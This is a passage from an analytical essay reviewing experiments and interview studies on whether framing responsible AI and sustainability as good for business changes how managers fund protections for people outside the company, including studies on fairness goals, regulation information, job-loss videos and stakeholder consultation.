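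We also don't know how many of the people who clicked ran a business. Facebook has no reliable record of who runs one, so the researchers targeted Canadians with interests such as entrepreneurship, human resources, shopping locally and sustainability. People who already follow sustainability may well prefer stories in which money isn't the motive. Users over 65 were the most likely to click on any version, and many have presumably retired. Facebook's software decided who saw which advertisement. The researchers checked that the audiences for the different stories were similar in age, but the audiences could have differed in other ways.

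More importantly, a click shows only that someone wanted to read more. Clicking takes little effort, and people may click on a story about children or a personal challenge because it sounds more interesting than one about an electricity bill. Luederitz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether this interest leads to lasting commitment or to action on climate change.

An experiment in Switzerland measured something closer to a business decision. According to NRP 73's *Not Only for the Money* (2023), a policy brief from a national research program, callers phoned 851 small and medium-sized firms in Lucerne and Zug to offer free advice on environmental management, using one of four scripts chosen at random. Two scripts stressed the money a firm could save, and two stressed how it could help the environment. Within each pair, one script described a gain and the other a missed opportunity.

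Sign-up rates ranged from about 10% to 12.5% across the scripts. The environmental scripts did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The brief concludes that the two reasons are equally effective, which is a bit too strong. With about 425 firms hearing each reason, the researchers could easily have missed a true difference of three percentage points, which is more than a quarter of the typical sign-up rate. They also acknowledge that the scripts may have been too subtle. In an accompanying survey, 84% of firms gave personal convictions as a reason for environmental measures and 49% gave cost savings. However, only 565 of the 5,232 firms approached for that survey responded, and firms with strong convictions may have been more willing to respond.

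I expect a sign-up to be a better guide to company behavior than a click or a rating, because the firm has to give up some time. But the advice was free, and agreeing to a consultation is a much smaller commitment than spending $1 million.

These studies give little sign that the business-enabler pitch would increase the budget enough to make up for a smaller share going to outsiders. The financial argument did better than the alternatives only in the experiment with imaginary supervisors. In the others, it did about as well or somewhat worse. But most executives already believe the business case for sustainability, so a pitch about AI risk could have more effect if it contained something new to them.

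The Swiss researchers also point out that an environmental appeal works for programs that bring firms no important financial benefit. Advocates can't honestly make a business case for those programs, so even if both kinds of argument were equally persuasive, an advocate who used only financial ones would have no argument for addressing some problems.

### Whether concern spreads to other problems

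Other experiments test for spillover, which is when a change in one behavior, or in the reason for it, affects a different behavior. For example, a company persuaded to test its software for bias because customers want it may or may not become more willing to consider job losses. Psychologists have mostly studied spillover in households and students.

In two experiments by Evans, Maio and colleagues (2013), participants read about car-sharing, and the researchers then checked whether they recycled. People who read environmental reasons for sharing a car recycled more than a control group, but people who read financial reasons did not. The second experiment added a group that read both kinds of reason, and it also recycled no more than the control group. In a statement from Cardiff University, the researchers concluded that spillover may occur "only when environmental reasons alone are made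 salient".

Steinhorst and colleagues (2015) found something similar for saving electricity. In a passage quoted in Common Cause Foundation's *Extrinsic motivations and the law of unintended consequences*, they reported that people became more willing to take other climate-friendly actions only after an environmental appeal. They warned that appealing to self-interest has risks.

Two related papers report on customers of a German energy provider over nine months. Some received electricity-saving tips that gave the potential savings in euros, others received tips that gave them in carbon dioxide, and a control group received no tips. Steinhorst and Matthies (2016), in *Monetary or environmental appeals for saving electricity?*, then asked how acceptable the customers found various climate policies. The carbon dioxide tips raised support for the policies compared with both the euro tips and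 no tips, but only among people who already felt a strong personal duty to save electricity. If managers respond similarly, appeals to responsibility will work best on those who already feel responsible.

Steinhorst and Klöckner (2018), in *Effects of Monetary Versus Environmental Information Framing*, tested directly for crowding out and didn't find it. After nine months, people who had received the euro tips were no less motivated to protect the environment for its own sake than people who had received none. The carbon dioxide tips did increase this motivation. Both kinds of tip strengthened people's intentions to save electricity, but neither changed their behavior. The study began with 657 customers, but the result on behavior is based on only 285. The two papers may share participants, so they may not independently confirm each other.

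In these studies, an environmental reason sometimes produced a benefit that a financial reason did not, but the financial reason didn't leave people less concerned than they would have been without any message. This is a milder problem than the one INSEAD Knowledge describes, where the business case reduced approval below the control group's. If the same pattern held for AI, the business pitch would do outsiders no harm compared with silence, and they would lose out only if advocates could have made a successful moral argument instead.

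*Engaging with energy reduction* (Spence, Leygue and colleagues, 2013) came closest to measuring the share of support that a problem gets, because its participants had a fixed budget to divide. British students entered their energy use into an online calculator that displayed it in kilowatt-hours, pounds or carbon dioxide. They then imagined dividing £100,000 of lottery profits among five charities from a list of 20 that included Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace.

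Only 20 students gave anything to those two. The five who had seen carbon dioxide gave an average of £30,000, and the eight who had seen costs gave £15,000. The difference was statistically significant, but these averages exclude everyone who gave nothing. Across all the students assigned to each version, including dropouts, the averages were about £2,700 and £2,400. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 102 psychology students, the donors' averages were £15,000 and £12,500, and the difference was not significant. The students' intentions to do other things for the environment didn't differ significantly either.

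Spillover of any kind seems to be weak. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki and colleagues, 2019) pooled 77 results from 22 studies and unpublished data. Taking up one green behavior slightly increased people's intentions to take up another, but had almost no effect on what they did. Positive spillover was more likely when a program appealed to intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, which gives the critics some support. But moral messages can fail too. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin, 2024) reports an online experiment with 10,670 people in Germany, some of whom read texts that praised climate action or condemned inaction. None of the texts increased uptake.

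Weak spillover also counts against the small-wins argument, to the extent that the argument relies on people coming to care more about safety in general. It provides little evidence about the version in which a first project makes the next one cheaper, since households that recycle don't acquire staff or software they can reuse.

Many people who worry about the business case recommend making both arguments together. Rode and colleagues do too, and they advise advocates to be open about the trade-offs between sustainability and profit. But none of their three groups heard both arguments, so their experiment doesn't test this advice. Evans and colleagues tested a combined message and found that adding the financial reason removed the benefit of the environmental one. Their participants were deciding whether to recycle, which is very different from approving a safety budget, where a manager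 may need a financial reason to get any money.

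## Experiments on AI decisions

A few experiments have asked managers, or people playing managers, to decide whether to approve an AI system, which is a different kind of decision from recycling or sharing a car. The researchers varied the company's goal, how they paid participants, or what participants read about bias, regulation and job losses. None of these is the same as telling managers that AI safety is good for business, but each overlaps with part of that pitch.

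### Growth goals and fairness

Kirshner and Lawson (2025), in *Preventing promotion-focused goals*, tested whether a company's goals change how people trade fairness against performance. They relied on a distinction from psychology between a promotion focus, which is a concern with advancement, growth and accomplishment, and a prevention focus, which is a concern with security, safety and responsibility (Crowe and Higgins, *Regulatory focus and strategic inclinations*). People with a promotion focus mainly try not to miss opportunities, while those with a prevention focus mainly try not to make mistakes. Similarly, a company with promotion goals aims to grow and win, while one with prevention goals aims to avoid losses and keep up its standards.

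Kirshner and Lawson ran four experiments with a little over 400 people in total. Participants read scenarios in which a company could improve an AI system's performance by giving up some fairness or explainability (people's ability to find out why the system reached a decision). UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation*, an article from the researchers' university, gives the wording used to set the companies' goals. One online marketing and retail company was "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms", while another was "maintaining its position as a well-regarded firm".

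In Study 1A, participants at the growth company considered fairness less important and were more willing to compromise on it for the company's benefit. Study 1B found the same pattern for explainability. In both studies, the statistical analysis suggested that participants were more willing to compromise because the growth goal made fairness or explainability seem less important to them.

In Study 2A, the researchers tested that explanation more directly by changing the conditions under which the supposed cause could operate, rather than only measuring it, and checking whether the effect changed too. The results supported their explanation. In Study 2B, they found that a first compromise at a growth company could lower the importance people then gave to responsible AI. Kirshner and Lawson think people at a company that aims to avoid harm feel uncomfortable after compromising and respond by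 taking ethics more seriously. In their view, a compromise at a growth company fits the company's goal, so people feel less discomfort and compromise more easily the next time.

The last result makes the first two harder to interpret. If a decision can change someone's values, some participants in Studies 1A and 1B may have chosen the unfair system first and then played down fairness to justify it. Study 2A makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

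The experiments were also small. If participants were spread evenly, each experiment had about 50 people per goal, enough to reliably detect only differences of a little over half a standard deviation or more. As with the experiment by Rode and colleagues, the effects may therefore be overestimated.

Another problem is that the wording of the goals changed two things at once. The second company was trying to maintain its position, but it was also "well-regarded." A company with a good reputation has more to lose from a news story about biased AI, so participants may have protected fairness to protect that reputation. In that case they were managing an adoption risk, and the same goal might do nothing to protect outsiders whose treatment would never make the news.

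### How much of this applies to the pitch

Calling responsible AI a growth strategy or an accelerator is promotion language, and a manager who hears it often might start to think about AI mainly in terms of growth. Kirshner and Lawson's results suggest that such a manager would care less about fairness when fairness reduces performance. This would resemble what Rode and colleagues found for sustainability, where making the business case was harmful for investments that weren't profitable.

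Kirshner and Lawson varied the company's goals but didn't give participants an argument for safety. Telling participants that their employer wants to be one of the largest firms in its industry comes close to telling them which choice the employer would prefer. Someone who sells safety as good for business takes the company's goals as given and claims that safety serves them. At a company that already wants to grow, this could be the best way to get fairness considered at all.

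Advocates who pitch AI safety as good for business use both promotion arguments (organizations will adopt AI faster and sell more) and a prevention argument (they will lose less). Appeals to responsibility can also take either form. The table gives an example of each for a company deciding whether to make its hiring software fairer.

| | Promotion | Prevention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business case | Fairer software will win us more customers | Fairer software will keep us out of court |
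| Responsibility appeal | We can open careers to people whom employers overlook | We must not cost people jobs they deserved |

"Keep us out of court" and "win us more customers" are both arguments about money, but only the second uses promotion language. The first should do less damage than the second if promotion language is the problem, and about as much if money is. The experiments by Kirshner and Lawson can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers recommend that companies set prevention goals for the teams that design and develop AI, which would change the company itself and not just how RAI staff argue.

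### Pay and the wish not to know

Participants in those experiments had nothing at stake themselves. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and made decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI system predicted which borrowers were likely to default, and many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the prediction. Some participants earned a bonus that depended on repayment, while the others' pay didn't depend on it.

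Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see predictions but more likely to skip explanations, by about 10 percentage points in one condition that drew attention to fairness. Participants who learned that the AI had penalized non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its advice. Overriding it could cost participants with a repayment bonus money, so they had a financial reason to avoid the explanations.

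The difference came from how Chan paid people, which suggests that bonuses for fast AI adoption could discourage managers from ordering audits that might reveal harm to outsiders. The harm would then go undiscovered, so no one would have to decide that it was acceptable.

The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender. This may offer some support for the business pitch. Managers who would avoid a "bias audit" might agree to a "model performance review", and they would still learn about bias if the review covered it. The pitch wouldn't help if the review left bias out because the budget was for performance.

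In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have helped them predict repayment. After receiving free information that made an explanation more useful, they were willing to pay 25.6% less for one. When Chan walked them through the reasoning, they were willing to pay 23.7% more. So people can overlook a safeguard's practical value, and a good business case could correct that mistake.

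### A moral argument can lead managers to drop AI

In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested arguments about whether algorithms can be fair. In January 2020 they recruited US adults with management experience through Prolific, about 500 for each of two studies. Each participant considered two cases. In one, a technology company could use software to score job applications, but 71% of the people the software recommended for technical roles were men. In the other, a bank could use software to set interest rates on small-business loans, but the software set slightly higher rates for Latino and African-American borrowers than for white borrowers.

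In the first study, a third of the participants read a *Fortune* op-ed before their second case. It argued that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, a view the researchers call "fatalistic". Another third read a *Harvard Business Review* op-ed arguing that algorithms, though biased, may be less biased than people. The rest read neither.

The fatalistic op-ed lowered participants' recommendation of the software by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to put about 61% of its readers below the average for people who read nothing. The other op-ed raised it by 0.19 standard deviations. When participants had to choose between the software and the existing human process, the fatalistic op-ed's effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

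Rejecting the software would have left the decisions to human reviewers. The researchers took the disparities in both cases from earlier studies in which the human process was more biased than the algorithm, so an argument about fairness pushed managers toward the less fair option. Many managers didn't know this, because only a third saw the figures for the human process automatically. Another third had to click to see them, and the rest got no figures. Seeing the figures raised recommendations of the software by 0.65 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of the fatalistic op-ed.

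The prospect of a fix didn't undo the op-ed's effect either. Participants answered again after imagining that engineers would spend six more months on the fairness problem. They viewed the software more favorably, but those who had read the fatalistic op-ed still recommended it less than those who had read nothing.

Cowgill and colleagues also asked participants how likely lawsuits or bad press were. Readers of the fatalistic op-ed rated them 0.19 standard deviations more likely than people who read nothing did, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The gap between readers of the two op-eds was clearer. So managers may hear a moral argument about bias partly as a warning about legal risk. The experiment can't establish that this is why they rejected the software, because the op-ed could have affected their legal worries and their recommendations separately.

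If legal worries do explain it, the problem is that a company can reduce its legal risk without reducing the harm. Human judgments are harder to audit than software, which leaves records that a court can examine. A company that returns to human review may therefore discriminate as much as before, or more, while bearing less of the cost, which in the earlier model means a lower internalized share. Prevention goals could encourage this too, since a manager who mainly wants to avoid mistakes will worry more about introducing a biased system than about keeping a biased process.

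Managers have some reason to worry that their choice of algorithm will affect their company's reputation. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged companies that chose either an accurate but gender-biased algorithm or a fairer but less accurate one for hiring or dismissing staff. The choice affected whether people felt like condemning or praising the company, which in turn affected whether they were inclined to speak badly or well of it. Approval of the fairer algorithm also depended on how much accuracy the company gave up. Participants knew which algorithm the company had chosen, but job applicants and the public seldom find out, so companies' concern for their reputation probably protects them less than these experiments suggest.

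The fatalistic op-ed combines an appeal to responsibility with a factual claim that bias in AI is unavoidable. A manager who believed this claim might reasonably expect more harm and more lawsuits. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that moral arguments in general lead managers to abandon AI. It does suggest that advocates who make a moral argument should explain what the company ought to do instead and how that alternative compares.

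Managers also responded to details that had no bearing on the argument. In the second study, participants read an expert's report for or against the software. Some versions repeated the argument in mathematical notation and came from a physicist instead of a sociologist. These changes made participants more likely to reject the software when the report opposed it, but had no clear effect when the report favored it. An experiment that compares one business case with one responsibility appeal may therefore partly measure which was better presented.

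### Telling managers about regulation

Practitioners often cite regulatory risk to win investment in responsible AI, according to the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) tested how managers respond to information about AI regulation. The paper appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024, but the survey dates from August 2019, when AI was much less common at work.

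*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment in more detail. The 1,245 managers worked in healthcare, transportation or retail, at US businesses with at least 50 employees. Four groups each read about a different kind of regulation: a proposed federal law on algorithms, the plans of the agency that oversees their industry, existing laws on negligence and discrimination, or California's privacy law. A control group read about the challenges of using AI, including bias, transparency, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation.

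The managers then rated the importance of five issues. All four texts increased their concern about safety and accidents. The texts on existing law and on privacy law also increased concern about privacy and data security. The text about the industry's own regulator increased concern about transparency and, less certainly, about bias. None produced a statistically significant increase in concern about layoffs and other labor issues, which managers already rated as the least important of the five.

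This is roughly what one would expect if managers attend to harms that could bring fines or lawsuits. A company may be liable when its AI injures someone or leaks their data, but usually not when it replaces a worker with a system that works properly. The researchers' Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, suggests that managers also responded strongly on safety because accidents are concrete and easy to measure. The finance department's demand for numbers in the earlier example would also direct attention to risks that are easy to measure.

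However, the contrast between safety and layoffs is less sharp than it sounds. Every estimate for layoffs was positive, and the one for the text about privacy law was about three-quarters as large as the estimate for safety. The researchers didn't report a test of whether the two estimates differed. A true increase in concern about layoffs could have been too small for the survey to detect.

Reading about regulation also made managers more cautious about using AI. On average, they planned to adopt it in 3.4 business processes over the following year. The text about the proposed federal law reduced that number by 0.55, or about 16%, and the text about existing law reduced it by 0.62. The text about the industry's own regulator had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The declines were mostly at companies with less than $10 million in revenue.

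The text on existing law announced no new penalties and only reminded managers of laws that already applied to them. Everyone faced the same incentives, but the reminder changed how managers saw them. A pitch based on avoiding fines might do the same, and it could then slow adoption, undermining the pitch's other promise that managing risk speeds it up. Outsiders might gain from the delay, but they would lose if the alternative to AI was worse, as in the hiring and lending cases.

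The managers also divided an AI budget among six kinds of expense. The share for developing an AI strategy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, from about 15%, in every group except the one that read about privacy law. Most of the increase was taken from the shares for training current employees and buying AI packages, although the individual cuts were small and uncertain. The total budget didn't clearly change.

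Cuéllar and colleagues say the strategy spending included ethical issues, but the category covered any strategy that fitted AI to the company's business. None of the six categories was for safety, fairness or help for displaced workers, so the survey measured managers' concern about different risks but not how much they would spend on each. Managers could even become more concerned about safety while cutting spending on training, which helps employees keep up with the technology.

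### Telling managers about job losses

Managers can respond strongly to information about harm to workers when they get it directly. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and United Kingdom in November 2025. About three-quarters said their teams used AI at least weekly. The researchers randomly assigned each manager a two-minute video about AI's effect on productivity, its potential to replace workers, or, for the control group, the companies that make it.

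The video about job losses lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it at work by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But it made managers who knew less about AI more likely to argue for it at work.

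The productivity video only roughly resembles the business-enabler pitch, since it promoted AI rather than safety. But its effect suggests that commercial arguments about AI, like those about social responsibility, may now add little to what most managers already believe.

The response to the job-loss video is evidence against the idea that managers ignore harms their company doesn't pay for, but it doesn't prove that they were thinking of the workers. The researchers estimate that lower expectations of AI's benefits explained about as much of the change as greater concern about its risks, and some managers may have worried about their own jobs.

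Whatever their motive, the managers' plans were not obviously better for workers. Those who watched the job-loss video also lowered their hiring intentions, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The fall was larger among managers who had expected to hire more people over the next year. Merritt and colleagues interpret this as a retreat to the status quo. Like the op-ed about bias, the video made managers warier of AI without leading them to do much for the people it might harm. The survey had no questions about retraining budgets or redeployment, though, so managers had few ways to say they would help workers.

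### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have told randomly chosen managers that AI safety is good for business and then measured their spending by type of AI risk. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, which researchers at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute registered for January 2026, is one of the newer trials on related questions. It varies whether participants think of an assistant as an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee, then measures how well they catch errors in documents and how they want their company to govern such systems. It doesn't vary the reason given for making AI safe.

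The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give managers a budget and a list of safety measures for the same company, such as reducing wrong answers to customers, testing for bias against applicants, retraining workers and preventing a harm 15 years away. All the managers would see the same costs and expected returns. One group would first hear that AI safety is good for business, another that it is a responsibility, a third both, and a fourth neither. With 250 managers in each group, the researchers could reliably detect differences between groups of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

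The experiment would have to let managers leave money unspent. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, the budget shares had to add up to 100%, so one category could gain only if another lost. If managers had to divide a safety budget that way, the experiment could not produce the outcome that advocates expect, in which the pitch raises the amount for outsiders without raising their share. Some of the measures should also lose money for the company, because Rode and colleagues found a difference for measures of that kind.

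## Interviews with people who do responsible AI work

Managers in the experiments made one or two decisions for a researcher, whereas RAI staff argue with managers about real budgets, sometimes for years. Researchers have mostly studied those arguments by asking the staff about them. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues reviewed this research, covering 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025.

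More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and the complaints changed little over the years. Staff said their teams were too small, product teams controlled schedules and budgets, and leaders objected when the work cost money or delayed a launch. Startups, which have to ship quickly to survive, left even less room for this work.

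That count is less decisive than it seems because it can include studies that mention the problem without measuring it. RAI staff are also likely to think their work deserves more money, as people in most departments do. More than 120 studies also report a lack of expertise or training, so a bigger budget wouldn't remove every obstacle.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in a favorable account of how the industry behaves. The finding about low priority is unfavorable, which makes it easier to believe. More caution is warranted about the progress the review describes, such as its conclusion that fairness testing, which individual advocates used to improvise, has become an established procedure at many companies since 2023.

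### What staff think persuades companies

Practitioners in these studies thought four things might persuade their teams or leaders to do more: measures that take less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers, and regulation. In the earlier model, better tools lower the cost of a measure, c, a new law raises the internalized share, s, and a customer who wants an explainable system adds a side benefit, g. An argument about long-term profit changes none of these, but it may convince executives that they had underestimated the return. None of the four raises m, the amount managers would spend because they think a measure is right.

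In their review, Deng and colleagues distinguish customer demand from long-term profit. In some studies, explainability work won support only after customers visibly asked for it. This demand gave companies an incentive, and staff who passed on the requests were supplying information. Telling executives that responsible companies do better in the long run is closer to pure persuasion. Deng and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on this argument can reduce RAI to branding, and they cite studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations.

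The warning is plausible, but shallow compliance isn't limited to work justified by profit. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, Deng and colleagues describe companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to people with the necessary skills. Companies may do RAI work superficially because it has low priority, whatever argument got it approved. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar companies where staff had made different arguments for RAI work. The review had little such evidence because few of its studies were controlled experiments.

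### Making it about the product

Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023 to learn what had worked in the past. Each interviewee knew how their company set priorities for responsible AI. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press as a motive, while good press seemed to matter much less. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready.

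Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described recasting responsible AI (RAI) as useful to the product or the company, and their arguments varied with the audience. Some said RAI would set their company apart from competitors that had mistreated or dismissed their own RAI teams. One added that a company can compete with richer rivals more easily on responsibility than on generative AI. Others argued that fixing a problem early saves work later. One recommended tying a proposal to what the chief executive had written about the company's values, such as rigor and quality. This resembles the approach that worked best in the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, which was presenting an issue as a good fit with the organization's mission.

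*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One of them, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product."

Presenting AI safety as good for business can help people outside the company. If speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some accents, fixing the problem improves the product and treats people more fairly, and it may hardly matter which reason the engineers were given. But the business argument works less well for harms to people who don't use the product. For example, if a navigation app stops sending drivers down a residential street to spare the people who live there, the app doesn't become a better product for the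 drivers.

Some arguments succeeded without appealing to business interests. Besides the participant who said that moral appeals often worked, another told Wang and colleagues that some people who cared deeply about AI safety could be persuaded to care about fairness too, by hearing about the long-term benefit to people rather than "through a lens of compliance." Staff who talked only about the product would have missed this chance to persuade them.

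Presenting AI safety as good for business also affects what staff ask for. A participant at a manufacturer with more than 50,000 employees said, "We try not to be a gate," and compared the job to a steering wheel. This person expected never to achieve the radical changes they wanted, but thought compromise did more good than being ignored.

Selling safety as good for business helps with risks that a company can reduce while it goes on building the product, but not when the product shouldn't exist. Several people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed gave an example of an ethical problem that called for leaving AI out of a feature. Replacing workers with a system that works properly can pose the same difficulty, since the system may have no fault to correct.

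The business-enabler pitch does not account for all of this. Most of the ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues had no authority to require changes before a launch. People without that authority give up little by promising not to block launches, and appealing to responsibility instead wouldn't have given it to them.

### Launches and numbers

Ali and colleagues found that product teams were generally friendly toward ethics work but resisted it when it threatened a deadline. Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of someone else's launch. Many teams consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any major change would mean a delay.

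The researchers also spoke to a few people outside ethics work. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and such issues "rarely surface." Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A business case can't do much for people affected by that bias if the manager it has to persuade doesn't believe there is a problem.

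Companies also judged their teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and expected ethics staff to produce numbers of their own. A doctoral student described interning at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team looked for evidence that slowing users down would prevent real-world harm. The evidence had to show convincingly that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting. He didn't think he had seen any evidence that concrete during the internship.

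The student's account resembles what critics of selling safety as good for business predict, which is that staff will give up on harms they can't put a dollar value on. But in his account, the financial test didn't come from anyone making a business case for safety. The company already judged its products by engagement, and his team was trying to meet a standard it hadn't chosen. The account is also one intern's memory of three months at one company.

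Numbers can also help people outside a company. Some product teams assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate. One participant, who worked on preventing abuse of a company's products, often heard this worry but found that the models didn't get worse in practice. Showing teams the results would correct a mistaken belief about how a safeguard affects their models, without harming anyone outside the company.

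Technology companies also reorganize their teams often. The intern had three bosses in three months. Each reorganization can break up the working relationships that ethics staff depend on, which makes it harder for one small win to lead to the next.

### The topics that get support

The participant who compared the job to a steering wheel found more support for privacy and fairness than for accountability, transparency, or labor impacts, and attributed this to how familiar people were with each subject. If familiarity is the reason, better education could be enough to get companies to address the neglected topics.

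But familiarity may come from commercial incentives. Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people at 10 organizations for *It is currently hodgepodge*, and 18 said they were comfortable talking about privacy and security. Their companies had compliance departments or specialists for these subjects. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, many European practitioners said they knew about responsible AI, particularly privacy and security, from the European Union's data protection law. A law can make a harm expensive, so companies hire specialists, who then make everybody else familiar with the subject. Companies rarely have to pay for the harm when their systems replace workers, so this process may never start for labor impacts.

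The evidence on fairness is less clear. Four surveys in the review compared how practitioners rank different RAI topics. Privacy came first in all of them, but fairness was among the higher priorities in two and lower in the other two. The surveys used different samples and settings, so their disagreement may have little bearing on any particular company. But it does make one manufacturer's enthusiasm for fairness weak evidence of how other companies see it.

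Three of the people Varanasi and Goyal interviewed also gave lower priority to values that seemed abstract and had no benchmark. Teams can apply standard techniques for interpretability, which concerns how well people can understand a model's workings, but no such techniques exist for avoiding harm in general. As in the finance department example, a requirement for numbers can exclude a risk without anybody deciding that it is unimportant.

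Where management ran the RAI program, teams mostly worked on values tied to the company's core business. One company had made trust central to its business, so its staff concentrated on reducing bias in particular models. The purpose was to keep users' trust, but this may also have protected some outsiders. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley et al., 2024) is less encouraging. Deng and colleagues cite it for the finding, mentioned earlier, that some companies are ethical only where it suits the business. It proposes review boards for algorithms, similar to the committees that approve research on human subjects. Such a board could address risks whose reduction earns the company nothing, but the study found that these boards are rare and often lack clear authority.

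Varanasi and Goyal report a case in which a team gave up on addressing a risk to people who weren't paying for its model. The company was building the model to automate street lighting for a client in the energy sector, and the team wanted to prioritize areas with more crime to avoid blackouts there. The objection was that people in those areas would only vandalize the lights again, creating a backlog of repairs. The team eventually dropped the idea.

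In another case, commercial and outside interests coincided. A participant from a small company in the hiring business told Wang and colleagues that it had to win the trust of underserved communities, and of small companies that couldn't afford biased systems. Otherwise, the participant said, "we will not make profits, we won't get customers." Bias against those communities is mainly an outsider risk for most companies that sell hiring software, but it was an adoption risk for this one because the company depended on their business.

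In a company like this, a business case should protect people well, and people can make that case without distorting anything. But the participant also said that the company's leaders were united behind its mission, that it was under less pressure to satisfy investors, and that it had used grants to pay for some RAI work. In the model, these advantages would raise m or lower the cost to the company. Its choice of customers may therefore explain less of its attention to bias than the quotation suggests.

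Even work that a company supports enthusiastically can serve a different purpose from the one staff intended. A research director who was helping teams make their models explainable worried, in an interview with Varanasi and Goyal, that the whole field was "largely an exercise in persuasion." Companies might use explanations to tell customers why they should trust the software, instead of doing the harder job of showing that it deserves trust. Two other participants had similar concerns about privacy and trust. In the model, such work raises g while adding little to B, as forest certification can.

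### Toolkits and the people companies consult

Many companies get their ideas about responsible AI from toolkits: software, checklists or exercises for building AI more ethically. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) studied 27 toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies, and looked at the reasons given in each one for using it.

Some toolkits described harm to people, while others described opportunities or financial, legal or reputational risks to the organization. In one guide, the company integrate.ai promised "quick business wins" and offered to show business leaders why fairness and transparency are "good for business." The reasons given also depended on the reader. Engineers and data scientists got specifications to meet, while executives and board members were told that ethics was a business risk and a way to stand out in a crowded market.

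People who control budgets tend to get the commercial argument, even from tools whose stated purpose is to make AI more ethical. This shows that the argument is widespread, but not whether it changes what anyone does. Executives may never read the toolkit, and a data scientist who runs a bias test gets the same result regardless of what is in the introduction.

Many toolkits also urge companies to involve the people their systems affect, but Wong and colleagues found little guidance on how to do it. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) looked at whom companies do involve. They surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking mostly about one system each person had worked on, and then interviewed 10 of them at length.

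The most common reasons for involving people were to understand their needs (58%), understand their concerns (52%), and make the system easier to use (48%). Only 28% chose meeting legal requirements, but those who did ranked it as very important. Just 11% wanted to give a say to the people the system would affect.

Typical users took part in 58% of cases. Among respondents, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people. At most about a third of respondents whose systems affected non-users had therefore involved them. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%, so at most one in seven respondents whose systems affected the public had involved it.

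These numbers are among the most useful in this research because they let us compare who is at risk with who gets attention. They also match the model's prediction for a company that mainly wants to please its customers. But consulting people is different from protecting them. A carmaker can make its cars safer for pedestrians without consulting any, and a company may consult users only to find out whether they like the design of a button.

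Kallina and colleagues also tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference for users, non-users or the public. The test had little chance of detecting a difference for the public, because only about five respondents had involved the public.

Eight of the 10 people interviewed said that what a company learns from consulting others can conflict with its commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management, which was interested only in the company's reputation. This person said "we'll do a bit" if there was bad press that would "affect our numbers."

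In this account, a manager heard about harm to a group of people and responded only to the part that could hurt the company. Critics of the business pitch worry about this pattern, but the account doesn't support their claim about framing, because management brought up the commercial reason itself after the employee had raised the harm to the group. A business case might have won more than "a bit" if the employee could have shown that the reputational risk was larger than management thought.

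Companies usually consulted outsiders after a system's purpose had been settled, which limited what the consultation could change. They mostly had outsiders test prototypes (42%) or try out the interface (41%). None of the 10 people interviewed described choosing a system's purpose together with its users or others it would affect. Residents consulted this late could perhaps ask a navigation company to suggest fewer shortcuts, but the company would already have decided to build an app that looks for shortcuts.

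### People who build AI agents

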